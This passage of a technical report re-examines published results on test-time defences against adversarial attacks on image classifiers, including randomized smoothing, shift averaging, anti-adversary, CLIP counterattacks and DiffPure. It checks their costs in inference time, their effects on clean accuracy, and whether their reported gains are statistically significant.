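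The prediction program classifies n noisy copies, counts the votes, and abstains if the top class's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. At a significance level of 0.001, with 100 copies and votes for only two classes, the program answers when the vote is 67 to 33 and abstains when it is 66 to 34. The test guarantees, with a probability of at least 99.9%, that the program either abstains or returns the class that would win the vote if the number of copies were unlimited, though that class may still be the wrong label.

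The certification program also calculates a distance within which no change to the image can alter the smoothed answer. It uses 100 copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a value p that the class's true probability very probably exceeds. If p is above one half, the certified ℓ2 distance is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. Even if all the copies agree, p cannot exceed 0.001 to the power 1/n. The largest possible distance is then 1.50σ with 100 copies and 3.81σ with 100,000, so a thousand times the computation extends it only about 2.5 times.

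Cohen and colleagues timed both programs on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The last column multiplies their times by 50,000.

| Program | Noisy copies | Time per image | Whole validation set on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 100 | 0.15 s | 2.1 hours |
| Prediction | 10,000 | 15 s | 8.7 days |
| Certification | 100,100 | 110 s | 64 days |

"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" reports certifying only 500 ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, certification took 15 seconds per image with a 110-layer network, or about 42 hours for the full test set.

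A user who only wants a label needs only the prediction program, so quoting 110 seconds as the latency of smoothing would overstate it by a factor of about 700. It would also be wrong to quote a certified accuracy next to a latency of 0.15 seconds, because a prediction from 100 copies comes without a certified distance.

### How abstentions count towards accuracy

Cohen and colleagues found that the prediction program abstained on 12% of ImageNet images when it used 100 copies at a noise level of 0.25. The calculation for the last column of this table excludes abstentions.

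| Copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 70% |

One sentence in the paper's appendix gives 4% as the abstention rate for 10,000 copies, but the table beside it and the main text both give 1%.

Accuracy on answered images falls as the number of copies rises, because the program starts to answer difficult images that it previously skipped. The base model answers every image, so a fair comparison counts each abstention as an error. Accuracy then rises with the number of copies, from 65% to 68% to 69%. Papers should report the abstention rate with these figures, since an abstention may do much less harm than a wrong answer if a person can check the image.

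When the number of copies rises from 100 to 10,000, the abstention rate falls by 11 percentage points, but the share of correct answers rises by only four. Most of the images that the program skipped with 100 copies were ones it would have got wrong. If the application needs an answer every time, the program can return the class with the most votes even when the lead is small, and the evaluator should report the accuracy of that version.

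Accuracy can differ between certification and prediction. At the same noise level, the certification program classified 67% of images correctly. It abstains unless one class clearly has more than half of all votes, whereas the prediction program requires only a clear lead over the runner-up. If one class had 45% of the votes and the runner-up had 20%, only the prediction program would return an answer. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since the certification figure comes from 500 images.

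An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly, so smoothing with a noise level of 0.25 lowers accuracy by roughly seven to nine points. The loss grows quickly with the noise. Accuracy measured during certification was 57% at a noise level of 0.5 and 44% at 1.0, even though each network had trained on images with the same amount of noise.

### Stochastic resonance: shift, align and average

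*Sub-token ViT Embedding via Stochastic Resonance Transformers* (2023) used averages over altered copies to extract finer detail from vision transformers. Lao and colleagues turned the idea into a defence, which computes

average feature = (1/N) × Σ gᵢ⁻¹ φ(gᵢ x)

Here gᵢ shifts the image x by a whole number of pixels, φ is the network up to a chosen layer, and gᵢ⁻¹ shifts the resulting features back. The horizontal and vertical shifts each range from −d to d pixels, which gives 2d + 1 choices for each. Every combination is a separate copy, so N = (2d + 1)², or 49 for d = 3. The rest of the network runs once, on the averaged features.

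Shifting the features back is less exact than shifting the image, because a feature map is much coarser. For an ImageNet crop, the last feature map of a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells, spaced 32 pixels apart. A three-pixel shift is less than a tenth of a cell, so the program has to interpolate between cells. Lao and colleagues compared the original features of a ResNet-50 with the realigned ones and found a cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) between 0.68 and 0.90, depending on the layer.

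In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they average after the last convolutional block, where a standard ResNet-18 then averages each feature over all positions and applies a linear layer. Moving features before that step has almost no effect except at the edges, so the method is very close to averaging the raw scores of shifted copies, much as Pérez and colleagues do with crops. The two methods differ more clearly when the averaging is done at an earlier layer.

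### Are the gains in clean accuracy larger than sampling error?

With d = 3, Lao and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 74.90% to 75.16% on ImageNet with a small vision transformer, and from 93.26% to 93.64% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. If they used the full test sets, the net gains are 130 images out of 50,000 and 38 out of 10,000. We can't tell from the two accuracies how many images switched between right and wrong, so the table gives the z statistic from McNemar's test for several assumed shares of switched images.

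| Images that switch between right and wrong | ImageNet, z | CIFAR-10, z |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 2% | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 8% | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The ImageNet gain is statistically significant (z above 1.96) if fewer than 8.8% of images switch, and the CIFAR-10 gain if fewer than 3.8% do. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Byun and colleagues, Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.01 changed 2.1% of labels. If averaging over shifts has a similar effect, both gains are probably real, but the CIFAR-10 one has little margin. With a test set of only 10,000 images, the same ImageNet gain would stop being significant once 1.8% of them switched.

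Other networks do not always gain accuracy. MLP-Mixer, a classifier without convolutions, improved on CIFAR-10 from 89.13% to 89.92% with d = 3. An adversarially trained WideResNet-34 gained 0.11 points, but a ResNet-18 trained with MART, another adversarial training method, lost 0.37. That loss is almost equal in size to the CIFAR-10 gain above and about equally well established. Transformation ensembling raised clean accuracy by 0.23 points on the ResNet-18 where averaging over shifts lowered it by 0.09.

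The paper gives the small vision transformer's clean accuracy on ImageNet as 74.90% in the table of clean results but 72.9% in the caption of the table of attack results. Measured against the lower figure, the defence would seem to add 2.26 points instead of 0.26.

The caption reports that the defence recovers up to 55.8% of the top-1 accuracy lost to attack, which is enough to check which clean accuracy is right. At a limit of 2/255, the attack lowers accuracy to 29.79% and the defence raises it to 54.94%, a recovery of 25.15 points. That is 55.8% of the 45.11 points lost if the clean accuracy is 74.90%, but it would be 58.3% of the loss if the clean accuracy were 72.9%, so the 72.9% is probably a misprint. Some doubt remains about which model or images were used for each table, because the top-5 accuracies also disagree, at 92.91% and 92.21%, and the published top-5 recovery fits the caption's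 figure better. The 74.90% is the right control for the clean result because it comes from the same table.

### Rereading the timings

Lao and colleagues timed their defence with a ResNet-50 on a 1080 Ti GPU. They report the total time and the time for the network alone, and the fifth column is the difference.

| d | Copies | Total | Network alone | Everything else | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
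| 0 | 1 | 95 ms | 7 ms | 88 ms | 158 MB |
| 1 | 9 | 114 ms | 10 ms | 104 ms | 225 MB |
| 2 | 25 | 133 ms | 19 ms | 114 ms | 384 MB |
| 3 | 49 | 158 ms | 28 ms | 130 ms | 650 MB |

Lao and colleagues describe the overhead as low because 49 passes add only about 0.06 seconds to a baseline of 95 milliseconds. The classifier takes only seven of those 95 milliseconds, and they do not itemise the other 88. They attribute much of the overhead to shifting and interpolating images in a Python loop, but the baseline uses d = 0, where there is nothing to shift. The 88 milliseconds could include loading and resizing the image, which an ordinary program would also have to do, or parts of the defence's code that run even when it makes only one copy. The slowdown caused by the defence depends on which of these takes up the time.

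| Definition | Undefended | With d = 3 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals, if an ordinary program also needs the 88 ms | 95 ms | 158 ms | 1.7× |
| Network alone | 7 ms | 28 ms | 4× |
| The 88 ms is work before the clock should start | 7 ms | 70 ms | 10× |
| The 88 ms is part of the defence | 7 ms | 158 ms | 23× |
| Network computation on a busy GPU | 1 pass | 49 passes | 49× |

The ratio of 4 is too low as a measure of latency because it leaves out the shifting and interpolation that every image needs. If timing starts with a decoded image in memory, the slowdown is about 10 times if the unexplained time is image loading and about 23 times if it comes from the defence. Timing an ordinary ResNet-50 program from end to end, without any of the defence's code, would show which figure is right.

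The 28 milliseconds for the network also look too short. A ResNet-50 needs about 8.2 billion operations per image, so 49 full passes in that time would require 14 trillion operations per second, but a 1080 Ti can do only about 11 trillion with 32-bit numbers. Cohen and colleagues needed about 1.1 milliseconds per copy when they certified ImageNet images with the same architecture, and at that rate 49 copies would take 54 milliseconds. Some convolution routines use fewer operations than the standard count, which may explain part of the gap. The copies may also have passed through only part of the network, or the timer may have stopped before the GPU finished.

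The drop in throughput does not depend on this. At 1.1 milliseconds per pass, a busy GPU would classify about 900 images per second without the defence and 19 with it.

Memory also matters mainly at full load. Each extra copy of an ImageNet image adds about 10 megabytes, so 49 copies of one image fit easily on any modern GPU, but a batch of 16 images becomes 784 copies and needs about 8.2 gigabytes. Processing the copies in smaller groups and keeping a running average of the features would save memory but take longer. CIFAR-sized images add only about 3 megabytes per copy, and the peak for one image at d = 3 is 261 megabytes.

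### Averaging only the early layers

The defender can save computation by merging the copies early. If a share s of the network's operations comes before the averaging, N copies cost

N × s + (1 − s)

full passes. The middle columns of the table apply this to a ResNet-50 with 49 copies. The last column gives the ImageNet accuracies that Lao and colleagues measured under PGD at a limit of 8/255.

| Averaging takes place after | Share of operations before it | Equivalent full passes | Accuracy under attack |
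|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 1 | 8.51% |
| First convolution | 3% | 2.4 | 16.91% |
| Residual block 1 | 19% | 10 | 22.44% |
| Residual block 2 | 44% | 22 | 24.88% |
| Residual block 3 | 80% | 39 | 21.76% |

Averaging after block 2 gave the highest accuracy under attack and takes less than half the computation of 49 full passes. Averaging after block 1 gave accuracy two and a half points lower, but takes less than half as much computation as averaging after block 2. With d = 1, averaging after block 1 would take only about as much computation as 2.5 full passes, which would be attractive if it kept most of the benefit. Lao and colleagues report only accuracy under attack for these options, so anyone who chooses an early layer still has to measure its clean accuracy.

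The attack in these experiments was not very strong. It left the undefended ResNet-50 with 9.45% accuracy at a limit of 4/255, while RobustBench lists 0.00% for an ordinary ResNet-50 at the same limit. The accuracies can help in choosing a layer to test further, but they probably overstate how well the classifier would resist a stronger attack.

The value of extra copies also varies between networks. Under the 8/255 attack, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 8.51% with no defence to 18.40%, 20.01% and 21.17% at d = 1, 2 and 3. The small vision transformer's accuracy rose from 4.51% to 11.66%, 18.78% and 25.77%, about seven points at each step. An evaluator who tested only d = 3 would miss that the ResNet-50 gets 78% of the benefit from the first nine copies, with less than a fifth of the passes.

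### Results against an attacker who knows the defence

Lao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who computes gradients through all the shifts and the averaging. They used the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and counted an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly under all four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Robust accuracy was 45.90% without the defence. The defence raised it to 53.68% when the attacker ignored the defence and to 50.95% against the adaptive attacker. The gain against the adaptive attacker was 5.05 points, about a third smaller than the gain against the attacker who ignored the defence.

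That result is better than those of three of the four defences in the earlier table from Croce and colleagues. However, Lao and colleagues give no AutoAttack result for the adaptive case. The shifts are fixed, so AutoAttack could run on the complete defence, as it did in the tests by Pérez and colleagues. Until someone runs this stronger test, the 5.05 points should not be ranked against the average gain of 2.04 points that transformation ensembling achieved under AutoAttack. Lao and colleagues also present the memory needed for an adaptive attack, 10.6 gigabytes for one ImageNet image, as an advantage of their defence, but this figure describes the resources an attacker needs, not the defence's accuracy.

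Additional copies may help less against an adaptive attacker than against one who ignores the defence. Averaging N copies weakens the effect of an attack most when it disturbs each copy's features in a different way. If the disturbances are equally large and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the average disturbance shrinks to

√((1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N)

of its original size. Lao and colleagues measured mean correlations of 0.31 to 0.41 in most layers of the small vision transformer under an adaptive attack. With ρ = 0.37, nine copies reduce the disturbance to 66% of its original size and 49 copies to 62%. The formula treats the network as linear for small changes, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests running the adaptive test at d = 1 before paying for d = 3.

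## Measuring defences that optimise the input or the network for each image

An optimising defence uses several network passes, one after another, to search for a change that suits the particular image, whereas an averaging defence changes every image in the same way. Most optimising defences repeatedly compute an auxiliary loss (a score that does not depend on the true label), run a backward pass to find how each pixel affects it, and move the pixels a small step in the direction that improves it. They then classify the result. Some adjust the network's activations (its internal values) instead of the pixels.

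### One anti-adversary step by hand

Anti-adversary, a defence by Alfarra and colleagues, has one of the simplest auxiliary losses. It changes the image to make the classifier more confident in the class it already predicts. An attack lowers this confidence, so the defence is meant to cancel the attack.

Suppose a classifier looks at two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and computes s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. The probability of "cat" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the rest goes to "dog". An image with the values 0.6 and 0.4 has s = 0.3, so p is 57.4% and the favoured class is "cat". The auxiliary loss is −ln p, and its gradient is −(1 − p) × (2, −1), or about (−0.85, 0.43). With a step size of 0.1, the defence subtracts a tenth of the gradient:

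x₁ = 0.6 + 0.085 = 0.685

x₂ = 0.4 − 0.043 = 0.357

Now s is 0.51, and the probability of "cat" has risen to 62.5%. The real defence takes two such steps and then classifies the image.

Suppose instead that an attacker has changed the pixel values to 0.4 and 0.5. Then s is −0.2, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 55.0%. One step of the defence raises this to 60.5%, making the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. In this toy classifier, a step can never change the answer because it always moves s further from zero.

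Croce and colleagues make the same argument about real networks. Apart from rare numerical effects, the defended classifier gives the same answers as its base model, so it cannot correct any mistakes. It can still look robust because the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which is only 0.0001 when the confidence p is 99.99%. Gradient-based attacks then have almost no gradient to use. Alfarra and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 79.2%. In the re-evaluation, it was 66.6% under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, and 63.7% on adversarial images computed on the base model. Both figures were the same with and without the defence.

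### The nine-defence study

Croce and colleagues used published code and checkpoints where they could, rebuilt the other defences, and chose a suitable attack for each defence. The table lists all nine results on CIFAR-10 in order of inference time. "Reported" is the previously reported robust accuracy, and the last two columns show the new measurements.

| Defence by | What it does for each image | Inference time | Reported | Re-measured | Base model alone |
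|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Solves a differential equation for the features | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Qian and colleagues | Takes one step towards what a helper network considers unattacked | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Alfarra and colleagues | Raises confidence in the favoured class (anti-adversary) | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Takes several steps guided by a helper network | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
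| Wu and colleagues | Raises the total loss over all classes (hedge defence) | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Corrects the activations at each layer (closed-loop control) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Mao and colleagues | Makes altered copies of the image agree, using extra images for contrast | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
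| Shi and colleagues | Makes two altered copies agree (self-supervised purification) | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Two rows use different conditions. The perturbation limit is 8/255 except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255. Croce and colleagues used the smaller limit because the defence's inventors had claimed 50% robust accuracy there, but only 11% at 8/255. The 34.5% in the "Reported" column is what Croce and colleagues got when they tried to reproduce that 50%. They ran the defence by Mao and colleagues with the smaller batches mentioned earlier, so that the test would fit on one V100 GPU. The smaller batches might have weakened the defence, but it scored 63.9% against attacks computed on the base model, almost the same as the published 63.83%.

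None of the five base models that were already robust gained anything from its defence. It is less certain that the defences made them worse. Croce and colleagues tested most of the defences on 1,000 images, so the 1.7-point loss in the first row is a net loss of 17 images. If 8% of the images had switched between right and wrong, McNemar's z would be 1.9, just below the usual 1.96 threshold for significance. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) later tested the differential-equation defence and hedge defence on three other CIFAR-10 networks, using all 10,000 test images. Robust accuracy changed by between −0.40 and +0.50 points, so these two defences probably make little difference.

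The other four base models had little or no robustness. The defence by Yoon and colleagues raised robust accuracy the most, by 33.7 points, but that gain is only half the robust accuracy of the smaller static Wang model on RobustBench.

### What these defences do to clean accuracy

The nine-defence table shows how much slower the defences are, but not their clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary images they classify correctly. Later, Kulkarni and Weng measured clean accuracy for three of the defences on shared base models, and Singh and colleagues measured it for two of them on another base model, shown in the last row below. All four base models were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10.

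| Base model | No defence | Anti-adversary | Hedge defence | Differential equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained with OAAT | 80.23% | 80.23% | 79.89% | 80.23% |
| ResNet-18, trained with DAJAT | 85.71% | 85.71% | 84.53% | 84.86% |
| WideResNet-34-10, trained with AWP | 85.36% | 85.35% | 84.78% | 85.25% |
| WideResNet-28-10, trained with extra data | 89.69% | 89.69% | – | 89.68% |

Anti-adversary changes clean accuracy by at most one image in 10,000, as the toy example would suggest. Hedge defence lowers it by 0.34 to 1.18 points. It starts from a random nearby image and takes 20 steps, moving each pixel value by up to 8/255. These steps change some right answers, although Wu and colleagues hoped they would change only wrong ones. The differential-equation defence lowers clean accuracy by 0 to 0.85 points. One of these figures is uncertain because another table in Kulkarni and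 Weng's paper gives an accuracy of 84.44% instead of 84.86%.

### Why pass counts do not predict the slowdown

In training, a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, because it computes gradients for both the activations and the parameters. A defence that changes only the image can skip the parameter gradients, and its backward pass then takes about as much computation as one forward pass. The table shows the estimated slowdown under both assumptions, alongside the time that Croce and colleagues measured.

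| Defence | Forward passes | Backward passes | Estimate, backward = 1 forward | Estimate, backward = 2 forward | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | 4 | 2 | 6× | 8× | 8× |
| Hedge defence | 21 | 20 | 41× | 61× | 46× |
| Closed-loop control | 5 | 4 | 9× | 13× | 59× |
| Self-supervised purification | 111 | 110 | 221× | 331× | 518× |

The count for anti-adversary includes an unnecessary forward pass in the original code. Self-supervised purification needs so many passes because it takes five steps with two altered copies of the image and repeats this for eleven limits on how much it can change the image. It then keeps the result with the lowest loss.

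The estimates work for the first two defences, which do little besides running the classifier. Closed-loop control takes at least 4.5 times as long as its passes predict. In every iteration, it also compresses and reconstructs the activations of each layer to measure how far they are from normal, which the pass count leaves out. Its base model is also a ResNet-20, which is so small that the fixed delay of starting each GPU operation may take up much of its running time. Hedge defence makes more than four times as many passes as closed-loop control, yet its measured slowdown is smaller.

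Self-supervised purification also has to create its altered copies, which takes time outside the network. The way the base model was timed is another possible cause. If the undefended run discarded the intermediate results that only a backward pass needs, every defence with a backward pass would look slower by comparison. Croce and colleagues do not break down their times, so these explanations are guesses.

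The same defence can also have different slowdowns on different networks. Singh and colleagues timed anti-adversary on an NVIDIA DGX A100.

| Network | Base model | Anti-adversary | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 0.276 ms | 1.513 ms | 5.5× |
| ResNet-50 | 0.369 ms | 2.768 ms | 7.5× |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.378 ms | 2.974 ms | 7.9× |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.862 ms | 6.838 ms | 7.9× |

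The number of passes is the same in every row. The times are so short that they are probably averages over batches, which would make them a better measure of throughput than of latency.

### Methods that claim little overhead

Singh and colleagues timed robust feature inference, the one-time change to the last layer described earlier, and found running times within 1% of the base models'. One defended network appeared 0.4% faster than its base model, so differences this small are timing error.

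On the WideResNet-28-10 with extra training data, the method lowered clean accuracy from 89.69% to 89.60%. Singh and colleagues report that robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.53% to 60.72%. The 60.72% cannot be right if all the columns of their table use the same images and settings, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks alone left an accuracy of 60.21%, and the full set cannot leave a higher one. The gain is therefore probably at most 0.68 points.

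The method's effect on accuracy depends heavily on the base model. On four adversarially trained ResNet-18s, the method lowered clean accuracy by 0.25 to 0.60 points and raised accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack by 1.1 to 2.2 points. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 95.28% to 88.53%, while accuracy under the same attack rose from 1.02% to just 4.35%.

Singh and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which chooses the directions to keep from the test images instead of the training images. On the same four adversarially trained networks, its clean accuracy differed from the fixed version's by between −1.96 and +0.09 points. On three of the four, it was also less robust than the fixed version to attacks transferred from the base model.

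Kulkarni and Weng select neurons instead of directions. Before deployment, they rank the neurons in a late layer by their importance to each class. At inference, the network first assigns a provisional class to a slightly noisy copy of the image. It then processes the original image, keeping only the neurons in that layer that matter most to the provisional class, for example 50 of 512 in a ResNet-18. Without the noise, the defence adds no robustness against transferred attacks, because an image that fools the base model also gets the wrong provisional class. The noise also causes most of the small loss of clean accuracy. On the WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy was 85.36% without the defence, 85.33% with neuron selection alone and 85.17% with the noise as well.

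There are two ways to rank the neurons. One switches off each neuron in turn and measures the effect, which took 28 minutes for 512 neurons on an RTX 3090 GPU. The other uses CLIP and took two minutes. On an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50, the slow ranking kept clean accuracy at 64.10%, while the fast one lowered it to 62.50%. The ranking is done only once, so saving 26 minutes is a poor reason to accept a lasting 1.6-point loss in accuracy.

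Kulkarni and Weng give the inference time as twice the base model's because the defence makes two forward passes. Throughput on a busy GPU would fall by about half, but the latency for one image could be much closer to the base model's. The GPU can process both copies of the image as a batch of two, because the provisional answer isn't needed until the original image reaches the late layer. In NVIDIA's ResNet timings, a batch of two took 6% longer than a single image.

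The third method is slow, though faster than some similar methods. In *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification*, Blau, Ganz and colleagues change the image towards each possible class in 30 gradient steps, penalising large departures from the original. The method predicts the class that needed the smallest change. A faster variant, Top-k, tries only the k classes that the classifier ranks as most likely. On CIFAR-100, applying the method to one network took 1,776 times as long as running the base model alone when it tried all 100 classes, and 146 times as long when it tried only the top five.

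On ImageNet, Blau and colleagues timed Top-k with a ResNet-50 on one RTX A6000 GPU at batch size 1. It took 90 times as long as the base model with either 5 or 10 classes, and 133 times as long with 20. The equal times for 5 and 10 classes suggest that the GPU processed all the candidate classes together. In that case, latency depends mainly on the 30 steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the 30 steps take exactly as long as 90 forward passes. A fully loaded GPU has no spare capacity to process the classes together. With 20 classes, each image needs 600 forward and 600 backward passes, so throughput at full load would fall by a factor of between 1,200 and 1,800.

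The next table compares the three methods. The results for Anti-adversary show why the last column matters. This defence seemed to raise a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 52.50% to 75.51% when Kulkarni and Weng ran AutoAttack directly on the defended network. But robust accuracy was 52.45% with and without the defence when they counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under each of nine different attacks.

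| Method and base model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Cost | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature inference, CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% → 89.60% | 59.53% → 60.72% as published | 1×, timed | AutoAttack on the defended model |
| Neuron selection, CIFAR-10 WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% → 85.17% | 56.12% → 57.88% | 2 passes, not timed | Worst of nine, three of them on the defended model |
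| Neuron selection, ImageNet ResNet-50 | 64.10% → 64.10% | 34.62% → 35.48% | 2 passes, not timed | Worst of nine, three of them on the defended model |
| Class-conditioned Top-20, ImageNet WideResNet-50-2 | 68.41% → 60.44% | 37.80% → 48.44% | 133×, timed on a ResNet-50 | AutoAttack on the base model only |

Neuron selection has the best-supported gains. On ImageNet, it gained 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test images, which is significant if fewer than 9.6% of the images switched between correct and incorrect classification. The Top-20 gain is twelve times as large, but the attack in that test did not take the defence into account. Blau and colleagues considered an attack on the whole defence computationally impossible.

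Their measured loss of clean accuracy also depends on the choice of images. In a separate black-box test, what appears to be the same WideResNet-50-2 scored 91.10% without the defence and 91.00% with it, a loss of 0.10 points instead of 7.97. That test used different ImageNet images, which were evidently much easier for the network to classify, and it may also have used different settings.

### Counterattacks on CLIP

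Recent work applies optimising defences to CLIP, which can classify ImageNet images without having trained on ImageNet's labels (zero-shot classification). *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* presents a test-time counterattack, the kind of defence for which Malik and colleagues proposed their strong-noise gate. The counterattack changes each pixel value by up to 4/255 to move the image's features as far as possible from their original values. The paper's own gate first adds weak random noise to the image and allows the counterattack only if this barely moves the features.

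The table shows zero-shot results on ImageNet. The attack takes ten steps with a perturbation limit of 1/255, and the attacker does not know about the counterattack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.69% | 1.46% |
| Random noise | 59.34% | 2.21% |
| Anti-adversary | 54.27% | 9.37% |
| Hedge defence | 55.06% | 7.46% |
| Average of transformed copies | 60.02% | 29.77% |
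| Counterattack | 49.39% | 36.01% |

The counterattack lowers clean accuracy by 10.30 points. Random noise alone lowers it by 0.35, so nearly all of the loss comes from the optimisation. On CIFAR-10, however, the counterattack and random noise alone both lower clean accuracy from 85.12% to 81.18%, which suggests that the gate let every clean image through and that the noise caused the whole loss.

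Clean accuracy falls by an average of 1.76 points across 16 image collections. The drop is larger on ImageNet because noise changes the features of its clean images less, so the gate misclassifies more of them as adversarial. Raising the gate's threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increased average accuracy under attack from 39.17% to 44.52%, but lowered average clean accuracy from 59.75% to 47.75%.

CLIP lost 5.42 points of clean accuracy with anti-adversary, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lost almost none. The difference may come from how close each network is to linear. The toy classifier's score is a linear function of the pixels, so a step cannot change its answer. Adversarial training makes a network smoother and so closer to linear, but CLIP had no such training, so a step can overshoot.

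Averaging transformed copies, as Pérez and colleagues do, is a strong alternative to the counterattack. Its clean accuracy is 10.63 points higher and its accuracy under attack is 6.24 points lower, though its accuracy under attack varied by about four points between runs. With these figures, the counterattack gives more correct answers overall only if more than 63% of the images are adversarial.

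At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the counterattack uses five steps instead of two. Clean accuracy on ImageNet then falls by 25.69 points to 34.00%, and accuracy under attack rises from zero to 12.68%.

The number of passes gives a rough idea of the delay. An efficient program would need two forward passes for an image that the gate lets through, one with noise and one without. A two-step counterattack would take about four forward and two backward passes in total, and a five-step one about seven forward and five backward. The features of the class names add no passes per image, because the program can compute them once and store them.

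FARE, a version of CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning, is a static alternative that needs only one pass per image. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet is 48.79%, close to that of the two-step counterattack. The table lists its accuracy under attack as 27.71%, but gives the same number for TinyImageNet. The published average over the 16 datasets is correct only if the ImageNet figure is about 14.9%, so 27.71% is probably a copying error. The counterattack's accuracy under attack is much higher, at 36.01%, but FARE was tested against an attacker who knew the whole model.

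These figures cannot be compared directly with those of supervised ResNets. An ordinary ResNet-50 starts at about 76% on ImageNet because it was trained on the 1,000 classes. CLIP starts at 59.69%, and its accuracy also depends on how the evaluator words the class names, so its control run must use the same wording. A loss of 10.30 points is 17% of the images CLIP classified correctly, but losing 17% of a ResNet-50's correct answers would be a loss of 13 points. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 with neuron selection had also already lost clean accuracy in training, while CLIP had not. The main CLIP results use a limit of 1/255, while the ImageNet results for supervised networks use 4/255. The slowdowns also use different units, because one pass through CLIP's image network does not take the same time as one pass through a ResNet.

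## Measuring diffusion purification

Unlike the optimising defences above, diffusion purification runs the classifier only once, on an image that a separate network has regenerated. How much accuracy it loses depends on how faithfully that network reproduces the image.

### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It begins by mixing the incoming image x with random noise:

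x(t\*) = √α(t\*) × x + √(1 − α(t\*)) × ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and t\* is the noising time, which runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise). α(t\*) equals e⁻ᴮ, where B is the integral of the noise rate β(t) from 0 to t\*. A diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one, and the classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues used diffusion models that others had trained on ordinary images, and they left the classifier unchanged.

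The next table assumes pixel values from −1 to 1 and the usual schedule, in which β rises steadily from 0.1 to 20. The noise column gives the standard deviation of the noise relative to the image, in grey levels. The times are for one ImageNet image and a ResNet-50 on a V100 GPU.

| Noising time | Noise in grey levels | Denoising steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22 | 50 | 5.58 s |
| 0.1 | 43 | 100 | 11.13 s |
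| 0.15 | 66 | 150 | 17.14 s |

Denoising removes the attack, which the added noise alone would not cancel. In the linear classifier at the start of this report, an attack of 8/255 shifted the sum by 0.96. Noise of 43 grey levels would typically shift it by only about 0.09, so the answer would stay wrong. Under that much noise, the diffusion model can hardly distinguish an eight-level pattern from the noise, so it removes both and fills in what natural images usually contain. Real texture as faint as the attack tends to disappear too.

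Nie and colleagues prove a result about each side of this trade-off. As the noising time grows, the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy attacked images never move further apart. But the possible distance between the purified image and the original also grows. With high probability, it is at most

‖a‖ + √(e²ᵞ − 1) × C + γ × S

where a is the attacker's change, γ is half of B, C depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and S limits the diffusion model's output. For a CIFAR-10 image at a noising time of 0.1, the second term alone is about eight times the size of an 8/255 attack. The bound is too loose to predict accuracy, but it explains why more noise is not always better.

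In the experiments too, clean accuracy falls steadily as the noising time increases, while robust accuracy rises and then falls. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10, raising the noising time from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by 2.01 points and raised accuracy under one attack from 77.43% to 81.40%. The paper's main results use 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks and 0.075 against ℓ2 attacks. One sentence in the paper swaps these best values, but this is probably a slip, because the next sentence fits the main results.

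The noising time determines the delay only because Nie and colleagues fix the step size at 0.001. The number of denoising steps is the noising time divided by the step size, so doubling the step size would halve the delay without changing the amount of noise. They found that reducing the step size to 0.0001 barely changes robust accuracy, but that check covers only a slower setting. The faster purifiers described below use larger steps.

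### Clean accuracy before and after purification

The paper does not list the clean accuracy of its classifiers without purification, so the base figures in this table come from other sources. The figures for the WideResNet-28-10 and the ResNet-50 are from RobustBench, and the figure for the WideResNet-70-16 is from Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*.

| Classifier | Noising time | Base model | With DiffPure | Loss in points |
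|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.075 | 94.78% | 91.03 ± 0.35% | 3.8 |
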